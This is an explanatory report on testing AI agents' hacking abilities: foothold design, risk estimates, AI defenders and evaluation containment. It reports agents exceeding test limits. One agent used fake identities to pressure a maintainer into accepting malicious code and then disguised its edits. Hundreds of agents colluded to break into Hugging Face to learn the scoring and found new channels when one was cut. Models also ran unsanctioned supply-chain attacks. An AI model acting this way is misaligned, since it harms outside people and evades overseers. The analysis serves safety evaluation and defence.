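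A permission graph partly addresses this objection, because a program can use it to compute what each of the 1,000 accounts can reach and count how many have a known path. The testers can then choose some typical accounts and some dangerous ones. But the graph leaves out forgotten passwords and unknown flaws, so an account that looks harmless may still be worth testing.

Attackers target some accounts more than others. Support staff may receive more phishing messages than other employees, for example, or an intruder may buy a particular login because it has broad access. Testers should therefore weight accounts by how likely an attacker is to obtain them, if they have evidence about this.

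On balance, granting the foothold is the right choice for measuring how well a model extends its access, because without it most of the effort can go into runs that never get far enough to test this. The objections are much stronger when one success rate from one foothold is used to estimate a company's overall risk, because extra runs from the same foothold would not fix the problem.

### Varying the starting point

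A better design would test the same model from several footholds on fresh copies of the same network. The goal, tools, instructions and token budget would stay the same, and each foothold would include all the access that the weaker ones give. The testers would also have to avoid giving hints along with the extra access, such as a network map that comes only with the ordinary account.

With 20 runs from each foothold, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

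| Starting foothold | Runs that reached the goal | Success rate | Change from the previous foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 1 of 20 | 5% | |
| Network position without credentials | 6 of 20 | 30% | +25 points |
| Ordinary account | 15 of 20 | 75% | +45 points |
| Administrator session | 19 of 20 | 95% | +20 points |

The result changes most when the agent receives an ordinary account. Getting the first credential is therefore the main obstacle for this model on this network, and the company would have good reason to protect its accounts first. A single test from the ordinary account would have shown only the 75%, not the change.

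Twenty runs would be enough to take seriously the largest gap, which is between the network position and the ordinary account. If the two were equally good starting points, a split as uneven as 6 to 15 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The gap between the ordinary account and the administrator session is less convincing, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

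Once a model always succeeds, its success rate can't show whether a better starting point helps. GPT-6.2 Astra reached its goal on Zero Energy every time from a network position, so giving it an account could not improve its score, but it could shorten the run. Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours per run. If the model needed only six hours with an ordinary account, getting the first credential would account for roughly nine of the 15.4 hours. Defenders would then know approximately how long they had before the model could log in anywhere.

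None of the five cases used this design. Mamun and colleagues' two scenarios start from different positions, the first from an administrator's session on a machine the attacker controls and the second from a jump server, which staff use to reach other parts of a network. But the second scenario is also more complicated and has a different sequence of tasks, so a difference in scores could come from either the starting position or the tasks.

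AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside, which is closer to this design. Adding a third start with an ordinary account would separate the search for a first credential from the later steps. It would also match the access that many phishing attacks give an attacker.

AISI could apply the same idea to The Last Ones without building anything new, because the range already has nine milestones along a known route. Testers could save a copy of the network at each milestone and start new runs from there. This could help explain why GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11, a question AISI left open.

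Suppose the testers started GLM-5.2 at step 11 with a full token budget and a short list of the credentials it would have collected by then. If it still made no progress, it probably lacked a skill that the next step requires. If it continued to step 20, its earlier difficulty more likely came from the length of the attack or the state of its notes. The testers would need to write the list carefully, because a tidy summary could help the model more than its own notes would have.

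## From test results to defended, real networks

An agent that takes over a simulated network has shown hacking skill. A company also needs to know whether anyone will use that skill against it and how much damage they could do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that hacking tests don't establish either, although many researchers treat a high score as direct evidence of danger.

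### What a capability score leaves out

A risk assessment usually identifies what could go wrong, how often it might happen and how much harm it would do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at the technology company Cisco, point out that a hacking test identifies a danger and shows how reliably a model could cause it. The test doesn't show how often attackers would try, or what a success would cost the victim. In symbols,

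expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm per success.

The risk formula in the previous section covers only the middle factor. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt an AI tool if it makes attacks cheaper, lets one person attack many targets at once, requires little skill, or gets past existing defences. The harm then depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people become able to carry out attacks.

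Cost can matter more than skill. Suppose a successful attack earns a criminal £10,000 on average. A hired hacker succeeds in 15% of attempts and charges £2,000 per attempt, so the criminal loses an average of £500 each time. An AI agent succeeds in only 5% of attempts but costs £100 per attempt, so the criminal makes an average profit of £400. A test that measured only skill would rate the agent as less dangerous, although only the agent makes the attacks profitable.

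Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example of a skill that attackers were slow to exploit. Studies had found that language models write effective phishing messages, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group's count fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down, then stayed roughly level. Writing the messages was therefore probably not what held phishing gangs back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda admit that slow adoption could also explain the figures. Better messages may also have fooled more recipients, which would not show up in a count of attacks.

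Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an intruder might ask a chatbot, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models agreed to answer at least 90% of the questions and correctly answered between 33% and 55%. The researchers still rated the risk as only moderate, because the answers would mainly help people with some expertise to use known techniques faster. None of the questions concerned lateral movement, so the experiment has little bearing on agents that work their way through a network without human help.

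An agent that clearly succeeds on a test network may not succeed on other networks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a completed task as a lower bound on what a model can do, but adds that it is unclear how well capabilities transfer between contexts.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the counterargument that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which skills attackers will adopt. They reply that researchers still have to set priorities. The early-warning argument seems strong for assumed-breach tests. A range like Zero Energy takes months to build, so if AISI had waited to start building one until attackers adopted such agents, the warning would have come much too late.

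### Which gaps later results have filled

Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend comparing models with the people and tools that attackers already use, reporting costs alongside scores, and tracking how easily people can obtain a capability. The table shows how far later results meet these recommendations.

| What the objection asks for | Later evidence | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | A professional's score on the 12 Linux machines, and a 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones | How often people would succeed on the large ranges |
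| Costs | Median costs of $168 and $429 per run on Zero Energy | The cost of breaking in, and what an attack would earn |
| Ease of access | The open-weight model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once | Whether such a model could solve Zero Energy |
| Defences | Tests with AI defenders | How agents would do against an experienced human team |
| Use by attackers | NCSC reports from autumn 2026 | How often agents extend their access after getting in |
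| Harm | National counts of incidents | How many of the incidents involved AI |

The most important change since early 2025 is that attackers have started to use agents. In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI hacking tools would spread to more state and non-state attackers. By November 2026, it was reporting a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers used agent software designed for penetration testing and either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They broke into some systems and knocked some services offline.

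None of the exploited weaknesses were new. The NCSC says the attacks were faster and more persistent than before, at low cost. This supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda's view of what drives adoption, and largely answers their doubt about whether attackers would use such tools. But the attacks were on services exposed to the internet, and an assumed-breach test skips that stage. They are not evidence that the agents went on to combine weaknesses inside the networks.

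Harm is harder to measure. ITPro reports that in the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, provided support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. These totals don't separate attacks that used AI from others, but they provide a baseline because they cover the year before the autumn rise. If agents make attacks more common but no more damaging, total reports should rise faster than nationally significant incidents.

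The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC considers a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware highly likely by 2028. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributes the danger to old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale, rather than to new methods of attack. The tests in the five cases can't confirm this forecast.

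### What the NCSC concludes from Zero Energy

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, responded to AISI's Zero Energy results in December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. But he said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real company networks.

These statements are compatible. Zero Energy had separate forests, protected administrator accounts and no neglected old systems, and many companies fall short on at least one of these. A company with weaker controls and nobody watching for intruders has little reason to be reassured by the differences between the range and a real network. A company with a good security team has a better reason to doubt that the result applies to it, because the models never faced one.

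Much also depends on how soon attackers can get similar models without an AI company's safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the July gap still holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027.

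That estimate is rough because AISI measured the gap on earlier models and easier tests. A model could match GPT-6 Astra on short tasks and still get stuck on a hardened network, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But if a capable open-weight model appears, its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor how attackers use it.

### Tests with an active defender

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI attacker could imitate known hacking groups well enough to mislead investigators, and included an AI defender to make the conditions more realistic. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to behave like one of five state-backed groups. The defender used either the same model or a smaller one that the researchers' company had developed.

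Each experiment lasted about six hours. For the first 30 minutes, the defender was alone and could change passwords, tighten firewalls and review settings. The attacker then received an entry point, while the defender monitored alerts and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. The researchers counted a run as a compromise if the attacker gained control at domain level or spread to at least three machines.

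| | Enterprise range | Military range |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 10 | 10 |
| Result | Attacker succeeded in all 10, taking 2 to 12 machines each time | Defender held or reached a stalemate in all 10 |
| Time an undefended attacker needed in earlier work | 4 hours | About 48 hours in total |

The choice of defender model and hacking group did not affect which side won on either range. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work by members of their team that found a network's layout can be a major barrier even to frontier models. The military range in that work represented two organisations and took about 12 times as long to compromise as the enterprise range.

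This also suggests a simpler explanation for the defenders' perfect record on the military range. The attackers had only five and a half hours, and would probably have failed even without a defender if the range was as difficult as the one in the earlier work. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans. A few long runs without a defender would show whether they are right.

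The earlier work is better evidence of how much defenders help because it compared defended and undefended networks. AI defenders reduced attackers' success rates by up to 55%, but sometimes made no difference.

In eight of the ten enterprise experiments, the attacker took over the defender's software for managing the network's machines and used it to control them. On a permission graph, such software has rights over many machines, so installing it gives an intruder new routes. A poorly protected defence can therefore enlarge the reachable set.

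Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent system they tested, and another works for the company that provided the ranges. They have an interest in showing that the agents are capable and the ranges realistic. This interest doesn't explain why the two ranges gave opposite results, but it is a reason for another group to repeat the experiments. The experiments also used only two networks, which may have differed in more than their layout.

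An AI defender may be unrealistically strong in some ways and unrealistically weak in others. It can read alerts all night without getting tired, and it can lock an account without facing complaints from employees, whereas a human team has to keep the business running. But a human team may know the organization's habits, for example that the finance director never logs in at three in the morning.

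Speed becomes much more important when somebody can respond. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance in each hour of noticing an agent and shutting it out. The chance that the agent is still active after t hours is

0.9ᵗ.

Against this invented team, an agent that needs 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, would last long enough about 20% of the time. An agent that needs 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would do so about 1% of the time. The faster model would be nearly 18 times as likely to last long enough, even though the two had indistinguishable success rates when nobody responded. Its advantage would be smaller if working faster also attracted more attention each hour.

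### When agents under test acted on real systems

In July 2026, agents in an AISI cyber test took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test. The table lists these actions by model.

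| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

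If the two models were equally likely to do such things, a split as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not, because one agent left public messages inviting others to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. This material was on a public website, so rebuilding the simulated network between runs could not remove it. The 21% figure may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour unprompted.

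About two weeks earlier, agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published an *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cyber evaluation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

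Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58%, but this figure partly reflects how readily the agents followed one another, since one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. It is therefore not the chance that a single agent would attack a company on its own. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the agents found another way to communicate after researchers removed their first channel.

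OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more widely. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The number doesn't show how serious the activity was, so these cases may not all have been break-ins.

### What the incidents show about tendency and scope

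The AISI and Hugging Face incidents fall between tests of capability and tests of tendency. The agents had instructions to attack, but the targets they attacked were outside those instructions. A proper test of tendency would have given them a harmless task. The incidents are therefore good evidence that an agent with a difficult hacking goal may go beyond its intended targets, but weaker evidence about an agent repairing a report or answering customers' emails.

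AISI's instructions may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. But agents also went outside those limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. The law firm Pinsent Masons also notes, citing AISI's technical report, that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

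It is therefore debatable whether the agents disobeyed anyone. A human tester would not need a written rule against deceiving strangers, and the agent's attempt to hide its earlier activity suggests it expected people to object. However, an agent that believed it was playing an attacker in a fictional exercise might also hide its activity. AISI says its evidence on what the agents believed is mixed.

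A test specification should count an internet connection as part of the foothold. AISI treated it as a way to download tools, but on a permission graph it also connects the agent to every public website and everyone who can receive a message. Testers will miss these routes if their graph stops at the edge of the simulated network.

Testers can study the same tendency without involving real people by simulating the outside world as well. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.) The Next Web put the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). A simulation cannot establish whether a model would behave the same way if it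 were certain the targets were real.

### Safer tests, and what they cost in realism

AISI's security team contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The general monitoring that detected the activity was not designed to track evaluations while they ran. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said in August that detection after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight.

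AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its work after making three changes:

- Evaluators must justify giving agents internet access, and finer controls restrict what the agents can reach.
- New monitoring follows evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions outside the limits.
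- AISI designs tests on the assumption that a capable agent may try to exceed its task, and checks that the intended solution works.

Testers may not know whether a task is possible on a network such as Zero Energy, which has no intended route, though they can still confirm that the instructions are accurate and the machines work. If near-impossible tasks make agents more likely to look outside the test, as AISI suspects, such a network needs especially strong containment.

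OpenAI took its most advanced models off the live internet during training. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI also told teams of agents to try to escape this environment and to contact agents in separate ones. This was in effect an assumed-breach test of OpenAI's own containment, in which the agents started inside the sandbox. They found weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about, which it says it has fixed. Singh reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

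An offline test is less like a real attack because a real intruder can download a new tool, look up a flaw disclosed yesterday, or write to an employee. Stored pages let an agent read documentation, but they go out of date, and nobody replies to its messages. An offline test may therefore underestimate what a connected attacker could achieve, although the Astra models solved Zero Energy without a connection.

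An offline test is more trustworthy in other ways, because an agent cannot copy a published solution, as one did in Milner and colleagues' study, or pick up files that an earlier agent left on a public site. Testers could measure how much realism an offline test loses by running the same model on the same network with and without a large store of tools and web pages. If the store made little difference, the lack of a live connection would probably matter less.

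### How results influence decisions

AISI passes its findings to developers, which can strengthen their safeguards before release, Eastern Eye reports. AISI does not approve or ban models, so a result affects a release only if the developer lets AISI test the model and acts on the findings.

OpenAI uses its own scale of cyber capability to decide how to act on test results. It rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and Axios reported in September 2026 that the company would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic likewise released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. Staged access reduces the number of people who could use a model for an attack, but does not change what the model can do. It also gives defenders time to prepare, though perhaps only the four to seven months before a comparable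 open-weight model appears.

Independent testers do not always see a model before its release. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in advance, but Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States early access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro also cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold later models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. By October, AISI was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the UK's AI minister (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). These arrangements are voluntary, as is the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House finalised in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

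Publication can also come too late to inform a debate about release. AISI published the Zero Energy results about three months after GPT-6 Astra came out. Outsiders could use them to judge OpenAI's Critical rating, but not to question the release decision before it took effect.

Defenders can act on the results without waiting for a developer. Haigh's advice to organisations covers every factor in the risk formula, as well as the harm from a successful attack:

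| Advice | What it should reduce |
|---|---|
| Take services off the internet if they do not need to be there, and use passkeys instead of passwords | The chance that an attacker gets a foothold |
| Protect administrator accounts, fix vulnerabilities within hours, and disconnect old systems that nobody can update | The chance of reaching the goal from that foothold |
| Monitor continuously and be ready to isolate machines | The chance that nobody stops the attack |
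| Keep tested backups and practise recovery | The harm if the attack succeeds |

Haigh acknowledges that this advice isn't new but says it has become more urgent. A company can use an assumed-breach test to find out whether better protection for administrator accounts has closed the paths from an ordinary employee's account. To test its monitoring as well, it has to let its security team respond while the agent is working.
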